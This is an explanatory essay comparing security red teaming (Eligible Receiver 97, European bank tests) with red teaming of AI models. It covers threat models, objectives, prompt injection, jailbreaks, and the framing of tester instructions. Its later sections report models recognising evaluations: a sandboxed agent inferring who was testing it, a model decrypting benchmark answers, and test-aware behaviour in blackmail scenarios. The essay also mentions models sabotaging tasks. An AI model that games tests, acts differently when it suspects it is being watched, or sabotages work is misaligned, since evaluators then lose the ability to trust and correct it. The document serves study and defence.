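# Red teaming AI models and red teaming conventional systems: objectives, knowledge, capability and time

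## What red teaming is in security and in AI

A red team simulates an adversary by attacking a system with the owner's permission, so that the owner can learn what a real attacker could do and fix the weaknesses. The target may be a building, a computer network, a whole bank or an AI model. Its defenders are called the blue team, and they often don't know that the attack is an exercise. An exercise with an agreed scope, period and report is called an engagement.

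### From war games to computer networks

The term "red team" comes from the Cold War. In the early 1960s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US military, ran simulated conflicts in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The practice soon spread beyond simulated conflicts. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, used a red team and a blue team to explore which company should get the contract for an experimental aircraft. Some organisations still use the term broadly, for any group whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. In computer security, a red team has the narrower job of breaking into systems.

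The usual example of red teaming's move to computers is Eligible Receiver 97, a US Defense Department exercise held in June 1997. Much of the record stayed secret for two decades, and Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, reconstructed what happened from declassified documents. A team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba and trying to force the US government to change its policies towards those countries. The team had no inside information and used off-the-shelf equipment and software anyone could find on the internet.

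According to the writer Fred Kaplan, whom Martelle quotes, the scenario opened with an attack on power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight American cities. The hackers then turned to the telephone, fax and computer networks of US Pacific Command and the Pentagon. The declassified papers also describe a third, physical phase, in which role-players hijacked a ship at sea and the script included attacks on two satellite tracking stations, in Guam and Hawaii, with hostages at one of them. The NSA team showed that it could get into the civilian networks, and it actually broke into the military ones and seriously degraded command and control.

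Keith Abernethy, the red team's chief targeting officer, said afterwards that the blue team was "on the run by the third day" and that the attackers had used only about 30% of what they could have. This is the attackers' own estimate, and Abernethy has campaigned for years to make the exercise public, so it should be read with some caution. The exercise led the Defense Department to set up its first joint cyber command in December 1998, which grew by stages into today's US Cyber Command. A Marine Corps general also reported that it was difficult to tell ordinary crime from a directed attack, and so to decide whether the police or the military should respond. This was one of the more useful findings, and a computer scan would not have revealed it.

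### Red-team engagement and penetration test

A penetration test is a search for technical weaknesses in a defined system, such as a payments website. Specialists probe the site and list what they find, usually with the knowledge of the people who run it. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's handbook for red-team tests of financial firms, praises penetration tests for giving a detailed picture of flaws in software and settings. But they often examine one system in isolation. They don't show the full course of a targeted attack on an organisation, with all its people, processes and technologies.

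Suppose a bank's website is secure, but a help desk clerk will reset a password for any caller who sounds senior and in a hurry, and the alert that should follow goes to a mailbox nobody reads. A penetration test of the website would find no problems, but a red team could get into the bank the same day because it can combine a weakness in a person with a weakness in a procedure. It would also learn how long the bank took to notice.

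Usage is looser than these definitions. European law uses the name "threat-led penetration testing" for what is plainly a red-team engagement. But the rules under that law require banks to hire testers who can do more than penetration tests.

### The European bank tests

The law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has governed the computer security of EU financial firms since January 2025. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). They follow the TIBER-EU handbook closely, though only DORA and its technical standards are binding, as the ECB (2025) points out in a guide for the banks it supervises. By default, the duty to test applies to firms whose failure would spread to others, including systemically important banks, the central counterparties that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets,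 and payment institutions that handle more than €150 billion a year. These firms must normally run a test every three years.

Five groups take part in the test. A small control team inside the bank manages it. Within the bank, normally only this team and the management body know about the test. The blue team defends the bank as usual. A threat intelligence provider, always an outside firm, studies who might attack the bank and how. The red team carries out the attack. Its members may be bank staff or outsiders, but every third test must use outsiders. The fifth group, in the supervising authority, follows each stage and approves the main documents.

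| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The bank forms its control team, chooses the functions to test, proposes flags and hires the providers | Scope document due within 6 months of the authority's notice |
| Threat intelligence | The provider researches the bank and its likely attackers and proposes scenarios; the head of the control team selects at least three | Typically about 4 weeks |
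| Red-team test | The testers write a plan and, once they have approval, attack the live systems | At least 12 weeks of active testing |
| Reports | The control team reveals the test to the blue team, and both sides write up what they did and saw | Red team within 4 weeks of the end of the attack, blue team within 10 |
| Replay | Both teams go back over the attack and the defence together, and explore what the test could not cover | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack |
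| Repair | The bank sends the authority a summary and a plan for fixing each shortcoming | Within 8 weeks of the authority's notice that the two reports are complete |

The intelligence stage makes the test "threat-led". The provider looks for what a real attacker could gather, such as staff passwords, internet addresses that resemble the bank's own, and employees' online posts about their work. It uses this information to build scenarios, each with a particular kind of attacker, a motive and a path from first entry to final damage. Together, the scenarios must cover disrupted services, corrupted data and leaked information. The European Commission lets the bank base one scenario on a threat that does not exist yet, but the others must be based on intelligence.

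Each scenario has flags, which are agreed targets that the testers must reach to show that the attack succeeded. One flag might be the ability to alter a payment order before it leaves the bank. Flags replace the question of whether a bank is secure, which is too broad to answer, with smaller questions that both sides can settle. If testers get stuck on the way to a flag, the control team may give them information or access, called a leg-up, so that they can still test the later steps. The red team's report must then list the flags it reached and missed, the routes that worked and failed, and any leg-ups.

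*What is TIBER-EU?*, the ECB's short public guide to the framework, describes the outcome of a test as "not a pass or fail". Even if the red team captures every flag, the test is successful if the bank learns why. Most of that learning should happen in the replay, when the blue team goes through the red team's account step by step and compares it with its own detections and log entries. Any red team action with no matching blue team entry reveals a blind spot. The cause may be a missing sensor, a rule that nobody switched on, or a person who saw the alert and did not act on it. Testing people, processes and technology together makes it possible to tell these causes apart.

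### How the term reached AI

Researchers were attacking machine learning long before anyone called it red teaming. Their first targets were classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort new cases into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. In a poisoning attack, the adversary adds examples to the data from which the program learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Spam filters are vulnerable because they learn from mail, which anyone can send. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters the input to a model that has already been trained. The best-known cases involve images, including stop signs that a vision model classified as speed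 limit signs.

This was academic work that no client had commissioned. People began calling such work red teaming once companies had AI products to defend. By 2019 Microsoft had a team for attacking machine learning systems. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts, in fields that included cybersecurity and biological risk, to probe its language model GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. That August, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, more than 2,000 visitors tried to make eight language models misbehave.

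By then the term had broadened considerably. Neither the GPT-4 testers nor the DEF CON visitors faced a blue team trying to detect them, and much of what they looked for was bad output that involved no break-in. People in both fields disagree about whether security and AI red teaming still form one discipline.

A model is the trained network. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text. An AI system is the model together with its filters, its tools, the data it can reach and the software around it. A red team can get different results from testing the model alone and testing the whole system. A filter may block a reply that the model alone would have given, and a tool may delete a file because of a badly chosen sentence in the model's output.

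A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they filter the models' outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards.

Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives its instructions and its data as one run of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. If a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page contains a sentence telling the assistant to do something else, the assistant may follow that sentence instead. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text that a stranger typed into a form as if it were a command. They call the web-page case *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker never talks to the model, and they also use "prompt injection" for a user who overrides the instructions of an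 application's designer. The victim of indirect prompt injection is an innocent user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

### Describing the attacker

The result of any of these exercises is hard to interpret without a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can do. The standard scheme in adversarial machine learning covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli set it out in *Wild Patterns*, their 2018 survey of the field, and the NIST taxonomy of March 2025 also uses it.

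Under *goal*, Vassilev and colleagues first list three aims familiar from computer security: making a system unavailable, making it produce wrong results (a breach of integrity), and extracting private information. For models that generate text or images, they add a fourth aim, misuse, in which the attacker wants the model's help with something its owner has tried to prevent. Misuse has no close counterpart in the bank tests, because a bank's attacker wants to damage the bank or steal from it, whereas someone who misuses a model may leave the model and its owner's computers unharmed.

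*Knowledge* ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the target, including its design and training data, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing and can only use the system as a customer would. Grey-box covers the range between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge of a commercial model, but researchers assume it anyway because a defence that works against a fully informed attacker should also work against one who knows less.

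*Capability* is what the attacker can do to the target. For generative models, the NIST taxonomy has four capabilities: sending queries, controlling part of the training data, changing documents or web pages that the model will read, and altering the model itself. Capability is easy to confuse with knowledge. Someone who can read a system's source code but cannot change it has gained knowledge and may plan a much better attack, but still needs some other means to deliver it.

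Biggio and Roli join the three headings in one expression. In simplified notation, the attacker's best move is

x* = arg max A(x, θ), over all x in Φ

where Φ is the set of moves that the attacker's capability allows, θ is what the attacker knows, and A measures how well a move x serves the goal. Enlarge Φ, and the best available attack can only improve or stay as it was. Reduce θ, and the attacker has to choose by a poorer estimate of what will work. So "the testers could not break it" means very little until someone fills in all three terms.

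The expression also assumes that the attacker finds the maximum. In practice, attackers and red teams have to search for it, so time is a fourth limit on any engagement. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate the weaknesses that people with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could exploit. The time allowed varies widely. Eligible Receiver ran for five days after a long reconnaissance, while the testers of a European bank have at least twelve weeks and a visitor to the DEF CON event had 50 minutes at a laptop.

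## What a red team is asked to find

A threat model describes the attacker, while the objective of an engagement is what the owner wants to learn from the attack. A thief wants a bank's money, but a bank that hires people to act as thieves wants to know whether the theft would work and how soon anyone would notice.

### Objectives in security and in AI

In a security engagement, the red team tries to reach the agreed flags and learn whether the defenders notice. Both sides can check the results, and they agree on what counts as a failure. For example, everyone at a bank would agree that strangers should not be able to alter payments.

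AI red teams have at least five kinds of objective, and one engagement may combine several. In the table, an agent is a model that takes actions through tools such as email or a file system.

| Objective | What the testers look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | The model assists a user who means harm | A chatbot coaches a scammer |
| Harm to an ordinary user | The model hurts or misleads someone who meant no harm | A chatbot gives false legal advice and the user acts on it |
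| Takeover by an outsider | An agent follows instructions that a stranger has planted | An assistant emails company data to an attacker |
| Dangerous ability | The model can do something risky, whether or not its safeguards would allow it | A model designs biological experiments well |
| Misconduct by the model | The model acts against its developer's or user's wishes with nobody attacking | An agent destroys company systems during a routine job |

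The legal example comes from *AI Red-Teaming Design*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A user who relied on such advice in court could face a fine. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI asked scientists to assess its o1 models on biological experiments.

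Unlike a red team's other searches, the search for dangerous abilities doesn't require anything to fail. A model that designs good experiments is working as its developer intended. The usual name for this search is capability elicitation, but CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that people often use that term and "red teaming" interchangeably. The confusion matters in practice because testers want a model's safeguards off when they are learning what it can do, but on when they are learning what a malicious customer could get from it. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a test without safeguards does not represent the product customers will use.

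Objectives also vary with who is testing. According to CSET, companies that sell AI products may worry mainly about false statements and banned content. National security bodies care more about harm to a whole society, such as help with chemical or biological weapons.

Many organisers never state an objective precisely. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six exercises, including those on GPT-4 and at DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found that organisers more often asked testers to uncover "harmful" behaviour in general than to investigate a particular risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, was no more precise. It defined AI red teaming as structured testing for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system. Its examples ranged from discriminatory outputs to "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors",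 which could include almost anything.

Testers given a vague brief may still search narrowly. In some of the exercises, testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, yet none led the developer to hold back the model. The developers may have fixed enough to justify a release. But unless someone specifies beforehand which findings would stop a release, it is hard to tell whether any could. Feffer and colleagues therefore want organisers to decide before testing starts how much risk they would accept.

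### Microsoft's account of 100 products

Microsoft's AI red team has worked with most of these objectives. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes its methods. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. In 2021 it worked mainly on application security, but it has increasingly looked for harmful content as well.

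The team describes every attack or failure under the same five headings. *System* is the model or application under test. *Actor* is the person the testers imitate. *Tactics, techniques and procedures* are the stages of the attack, the method used at each stage and the exact steps to repeat the attack. *Weakness* is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and *impact* is the damage that follows.

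A scammer might send a message with hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant summarises their email, causing the assistant to show the user a malicious link. The actor is the scammer, the technique is indirect prompt injection, and the weakness is the model's difficulty separating instructions from the text it is reading. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malicious software.

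Impact comes last in the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to start there and work back to the ways someone could cause it. The same model could help a novelist or summarise patient records, where a mistake matters far more. A team that began with its favourite attacks could easily overlook this difference.

Unlike in security practice, the actor in this scheme need not be hostile. Two of the five published case studies have an innocent actor. In one, the testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who spoke of self-harm, to see how a chatbot would reply. In the other, they asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss, without mentioning gender. They ran each prompt 50 times, because a single picture of a female secretary would not be evidence of a tendency, and labelled the people in the pictures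 by hand.

The other three case studies involve attackers. The team got a model that reads images to produce content that could aid crime, and found its image input much more vulnerable than its text input. It also built a working demonstration of an automated scam, in which a leading language model held a spoken conversation with the victim. In a video-processing application, the team found an ordinary security flaw, an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems without fooling a model. The developers updated the component and isolated it.

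Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it "probably worse" for a system to produce harmful content for an innocent user than to produce the same content for an attacker. That seems right, because an attacker has to want the content and work for it, whereas an accidental failure can reach anyone who makes an ordinary request. Yet according to their paper, most safety research assumes a hostile user.

The case studies are more useful as illustrations than as measurements, because Bullwinkel and colleagues give no failure rates for them. For the gender test, they print four sample pictures but report no tally.

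### Four test cases

Whether all of this work counts as red teaming depends on the definition, and at least four are in use. Under the security definition, testers imitate an adversary trying to reach a flag without alerting the defenders. Under the prompting definition, they write prompts to make a model break its developer's rules. CSET (2024) found that most people at that year's DEF CON meant this by AI red teaming. The executive order's definition covers any structured search for flaws. Microsoft's team, in practice, imitates anyone, hostile or not, whose use of a system could lead to harm.

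| Case | Security | Prompting | Executive order | Microsoft's practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An image generator returns stereotypes to an innocent request | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot gives forbidden information that any web search would find | Only if the owner makes it a flag | Yes | Yes, if the information counts as harmful | Yes, if some harm could follow |
| An assistant leaks a file because of instructions in an email | Yes | Only if the testers can send the email | Yes | Yes |
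| A model sabotages its task with no attacker present | No | No | Yes | Unclear |

In the stereotype case there is no attacker, so a security team would have nobody to imitate and no reason to look. The executive order, however, explicitly names discriminatory outputs. Specialists also disagree about whether AI red teaming has to be adversarial. Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop generally agreed that it involves adversarial methods, but some researchers argue that it no longer has to, because the term now covers safety as well as security. The label matters most when a company divides up the work. If the company assigns "red teaming" to its security department, it may unintentionally end up with no test for stereotypes.

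In the web-search case, the hardest one, the chatbot broke a rule but the user gained nothing. Feffer and colleagues note that "how to build a bomb?" is a default test question, although related information appears on Wikipedia and in popular fiction. Researchers use it because developers say their models will refuse, so an answer shows that the safeguard is brittle. The question is a reasonable stand-in, because a safeguard that fails on freely available material may also fail on something truly dangerous if it protects both. But the answer is evidence about the safeguard, and counting it as harm is a mistake unless the testers show that the user can now do something that a search engine would not have made possible.

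The leaked file satisfies, or nearly satisfies, all four definitions. There is an outsider, a victim and a stolen file, and the company's defenders may or may not notice the outgoing message. But a tester at an ordinary chat window cannot reproduce this attack, because it works only when the assistant has a mailbox and access to company data. A red team that tests the model alone will therefore miss it, even if the team is very good at writing prompts.

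Sabotage by the model is the hardest finding to fit into conventional security categories. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that the software itself is the adversary, which differs substantially from the usual threat models. The nearest parallel is the insider threat, in which a trusted employee turns against the employer. Microsoft's scheme also fits poorly because its actor is a person. Testers could list the innocent user who assigned the task as the actor, and CSET does something similar with an assistant that destroys infrastructure on its own, but this hardly explains what went wrong, since it only records who was present.

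CSET adds that a tool for tricking assistants with planted emails would not fully represent the risk of an assistant doing damage unprompted. So a company could fix every leak its red team found and still know very little about the risk of sabotage. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues thought that misaligned systems, which act against their developers' intentions, then posed very little risk, but they expected the concern to grow as agents became more capable.

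### Broken rules and actual harm

The most common complaint from the security side concerns cases like the web-search one. Sinha and colleagues say that AI red teams often look only at the model, leave the threat model unstated and ignore easier routes to the same end. They also criticise researchers for chasing small gains in attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result, without asking what damage would follow. In a review they cite of 99 AI papers and 69 security papers, none of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which a security team and its client normally agree on the scope and objective. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component.

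Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that tests models, make a similar complaint in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025). They argue that no definition of "harmful" suits every product, since content that helps a novelist may be unsuitable for a children's maths tutor. They want testers to work from a particular product's safety rules and a realistic picture of an attacker, and they want some testers to behave like ordinary office workers.

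Interviews with practitioners support part of the complaint. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. Twenty described red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They judged the search by its attack success rate, how much of the space it covered and how varied the prompts were. The other two treated red teaming as a way of detecting inappropriate content. The interviewers often found that the question of "risk for whom" had not been addressed. Nineteen of the 22 worked on single exchanges rather than longer conversations, and none had collaborated on red teaming with experts outside computer science.

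One practitioner told the interviewers that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem", because a model may answer a dangerous question with inaccurate or fictional instructions. Another removed about 100 copyright prompts from a well-known collection because he disagreed with what it counted as a violation. People who reuse such a collection usually adopt its definition of harm, and the interviewers found that they rarely challenged it.

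This is good evidence about academic research and much weaker evidence about company red teams. Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students. The researchers invited 16 industry practitioners, but only three agreed to take part. They found candidates through public collections of prompts, so people who think of red teaming in terms of prompts were bound to dominate.

Developers can reasonably reply that they cannot rank harms they have not yet discovered. Ahmad and colleagues list discovering new risks first among the purposes of OpenAI's external red teaming. When testers tried the speech features of GPT-4o, for example, they found that the model sometimes produced unintended imitations of the user's voice. A list of known attackers and their aims would probably not have led anyone to that failure. For such exploratory work, OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions and lets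 them test as they choose. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly argue that standard safety tests measure harms people already recognise, while red teams can help define new ones. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of current practice as covering the entire "harm surface" of a model or system.

The two positions are compatible if broad discovery comes first and ranking follows. A bank can rank its risks before a test because it has long experience of fraud and can consult a threat intelligence provider. A developer with a new kind of model has much less information, so it makes sense to explore widely. Even then, Ahmad and colleagues want each area of testing to begin, ideally, with a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The complaint is valid against a team that stops after exploring and presents the number of broken rules as a measure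 of danger.

### How instructions shape the results

Testers learn the objective from their instructions, and the wording can change what they find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 past exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and identified thirteen dimensions on which the instructions varied.

Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it names the risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine concern the set-up:

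- the testers' expertise, their incentives, their roles and whether they work at the same time
- the target and the limits on what testers may do to it
- the time or number of attempts allowed
- the scoring and the format of the reports

AI red-teaming exercises varied widely in how specific their goals were. One simply told people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories.

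The researchers then ran a simulation. They took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm: to a person's autonomy, to the body and to the mind. Each version named the harm at one of three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five target models. That came to 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 gave usable results. A separate model scored every reply on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

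| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Instructions with worked examples had a success rate about 50% higher than those without. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a formal definition may trigger the target's refusals. The effect of detail varied by kind of harm, which the averages hide. More detail lowered the success rate for physical harm and harm to autonomy, but for psychological harm the most detailed instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%.

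The study also compared the effect of the instructions with the effect of the target. A typical change of target model, meaning one standard deviation, multiplied the odds of a successful attack by 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied them by 1.24. Since the kind of harm is the red team's objective, what the team was asked to find mattered nearly as much as which model it tested.

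The evidence is firmer for the kind of harm and the level of detail, which the researchers controlled, than for length, examples and definitions, which they did not assign separately. The examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, so some other difference between those sets could explain part of the effect. All the attackers were language models, and people might respond differently. The pattern held when the researchers used a stronger commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target. Still, instructions, kinds of harm and target models together explained only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes.

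Even effects of this size make it risky to compare published success rates. If one developer reports 15% and another 20%, the gap could come from a few worked examples in the second developer's instructions. A low rate is also weak reassurance about harms the instructions left out, since, as Feffer and colleagues write, "an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". They want organisations to publish their instructions with their results, or at least to describe them on the thirteen dimensions when the exact wording could help an attacker.

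## Whether a model is a different kind of target from software

Security teams have tested software for decades, and how much of their experience AI red teams can reuse depends partly on whether a model is just another piece of software. People who think a model is different usually give four reasons: its output varies between runs, no written specification defines a failure, nobody can read its internals, and it may detect a test and behave differently. Ordinary software offers a counterexample to each, but some are more convincing than others.

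### Output that varies between runs

A language model usually picks each word partly at random from likely candidates, so the same prompt may produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. *How Red Teams are Reinventing Cybersecurity for the Age of AI* (Pulsipher, 2025) argues that red teams must change their tactics to deal with such "unpredictable behaviors".

Spring and Bawa, of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reply in *AI Red Teaming* that software has always been unpredictable. Their main example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software led to several deaths in the 1980s. The flaw was a race condition, an error that appears when operations happen to run in the wrong order. Race conditions occur intermittently, and engineers often struggle to reproduce them.

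Small changes in input can also have large effects on ordinary software. In 2021, researchers found a flaw in NGINX, a popular web server, that could let an attacker take over the machine by changing one or a few bytes of network traffic. Some programs, such as those that generate cryptographic keys, are random by design.

Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem, which concerns any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It states that no algorithm can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program has that property. This rules out a universal safety checker. Engineers can still prove that a particular program has a particular property, and they do so for some critical software. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that models and ordinary programs are equally hard to check.

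The other examples show that variation is not unique to AI, but it is much more widespread there. A race condition is a defect in a program that otherwise behaves consistently, and engineers who understand it can remove it. In a chatbot, variation affects nearly every answer, and developers want some of it because repetitive answers are dull. The main consequence for a red team is that testers have to repeat an attack and report how often it worked.

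It is harder to know where to look for flaws in a model than in conventional software. Sinha and colleagues observe that common software flaws tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as failing to check user input or setting access permissions wrongly. But people routinely mispredict how models will succeed and fail, and some failures appear only in rare situations. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend randomised tests under varied conditions.

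### No written definition of failure

A bank's testers have flags to show whether an attack succeeded. AI developers publish documents about how their models should behave, but many of the principles in them need interpretation, so someone still has to decide whether a particular answer was harmful.

At the second Generative Red Team event at DEF CON, a team of human judges worked through the weekend to assess every report. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* calls classifying failures "deeply subjective" and adds that automated tools cannot show testers which kinds of flaw to look for.

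Human judging is slow, so researchers often use another model as the judge. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) examined sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, in several generations of Google's Gemini models. The main judge was also a Gemini model. The researchers acknowledged that it might favour Gemini models, and compared it with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Gemini judge was stricter than the DeepSeek one.

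Five people also rated 73 of the answers, producing 236 ratings. The researchers chose answers on which the judge's own votes varied widely. This was a sensible use of limited human time, but an answer that the judge scores wrongly in the same way every time would never reach a person. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has developed a statistical method for assessing how reliable automated judges are, according to AISI's index of its work.

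Conventional software can also lack a complete specification. Spring and Bawa give the example of automatic brakes, which have to cope with unexpected pedestrians, slippery roads and drivers who follow too closely. Designers can't list every situation, so they have to decide how large a safety margin to allow, but everyone agrees that a collision is a failure.

Social media is a closer parallel. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares AI red teaming with content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a platform should remove. Early moderators followed the rule "Feel bad? Take it down". A website that hosts posts can be entirely conventional software, but its owner still needs people to judge the posts.

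An AI assistant that emails a confidential file to a stranger has failed by any ordinary security standard, and no panel is needed to decide that. The need for judgement therefore depends more on the objective than on the technology. A red team trying to extract confidential files can define success much as a bank's testers do, but one trying to elicit offensive answers needs people to judge which answers are offensive.

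### Internals that nobody can read

Programmers write source code so that other people can read it, but a large model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted. An engineer can inspect every one of them without learning why the model refused a request.

Sinha and colleagues list opacity among the properties that distinguish AI from traditional software, but name exceptions. Security testers have worked for years with the many commercial programs that reach customers as binaries, which contain machine instructions without the source code. They have also worked for years with programs that run on the vendor's computers, where customers see only inputs and outputs.

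This parallel fits an outside tester better than it fits the owner. The vendor of a closed program normally has the source code, so when a red team reports a crash, the vendor's engineers can read the code to look for the faulty lines, though they may struggle to find them, especially with a race condition. A model's developer has full access to the model and still may not be able to explain a failure.

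Researchers can still extract some information from a model's internals. One method uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect a distinction from the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes on six models to distinguish test prompts from prompts from real use. The probes scored above 0.7 AUROC on all six, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

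AUROC measures how well a set of scores separates two groups:

AUROC = probability that a random test prompt scores higher than a random real one

Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high score shows that the information the probe looks for is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it.

### A target that recognises the test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests. The software relied on signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Some malicious software similarly stays inactive when it detects a security researcher's machine.

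Bank staff would also probably be more careful if they knew a red-team test was under way, which is one reason the control team keeps it secret. Security testers are therefore used to targets that might recognise a test. But a language model can acquire this ability without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the routine that detected emissions tests, and investigators could look for it in the code.

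#### How well models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in twelve models. They collected 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked it questions such as whether the interaction was an evaluation.

Wording matters, so they started with 20 questions and used a fifth of the records to find the best combination of up to five for each model. An answer of "test" counted as 1 and "real use" as 0. With K questions and answers v₁ to v_K, the score for a record was the average:

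P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

They then calculated how well these scores separated the tests from real use.

| Models | AUROC, from oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (three models) | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI (three models) | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google (two models) | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Between 0.78 and 0.81 |

In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Part of the rise across Anthropic's models may be due to size, because the oldest one tested comes from the company's line of small models. In 2025 Needham and colleagues had reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks, but they used a different set of records.

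Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, which the researchers did not test. The scores may also partly reflect writing style. In a side experiment with six models, 11.25% of the variation in P(eval) for real-use records depended on which model had produced the record. All six judges rated records from one of Anthropic's Claude models as the most like real use.

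The ability to recognize tests has also spread quickly between countries. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of their US counterparts within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to Neo Research and lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

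#### What agents can learn about the test environment

An agent with tools can look for further clues. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (April 2026) describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Researchers put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to outside systems, and asked it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it.

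The agent identified AISI by name, worked out which cloud company supplied the computers, and inferred the full name of the employee running the agent. It reconstructed an accurate timeline of some of AISI's research from a list of more than a thousand model names, and it concluded that it was in an evaluation. The researchers tried to close the gaps after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

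AISI had told the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows what an agent can discover but not how often one would investigate without being told. Removing more clues may not help because, as AISI points out, an unusually empty environment can itself suggest a test.

Sometimes a model identifies the exact test it is taking. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and decrypted its answers. A score that includes such cases does not measure only web research.

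#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Evaluators have already discarded results because models seemed to recognize that they were being tested. Anthropic did not publish full results from a set of extreme scenarios in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which calls test recognition "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", mentions that an outside evaluator later declined to give any assessment of another model for a similar reason.

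It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what a model does. Researchers can study this by editing a model's written reasoning to add or delete remarks about being in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises two such experiments. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that the edits changed how often a model acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that they had at most small effects on the answers of models with downloadable weights.

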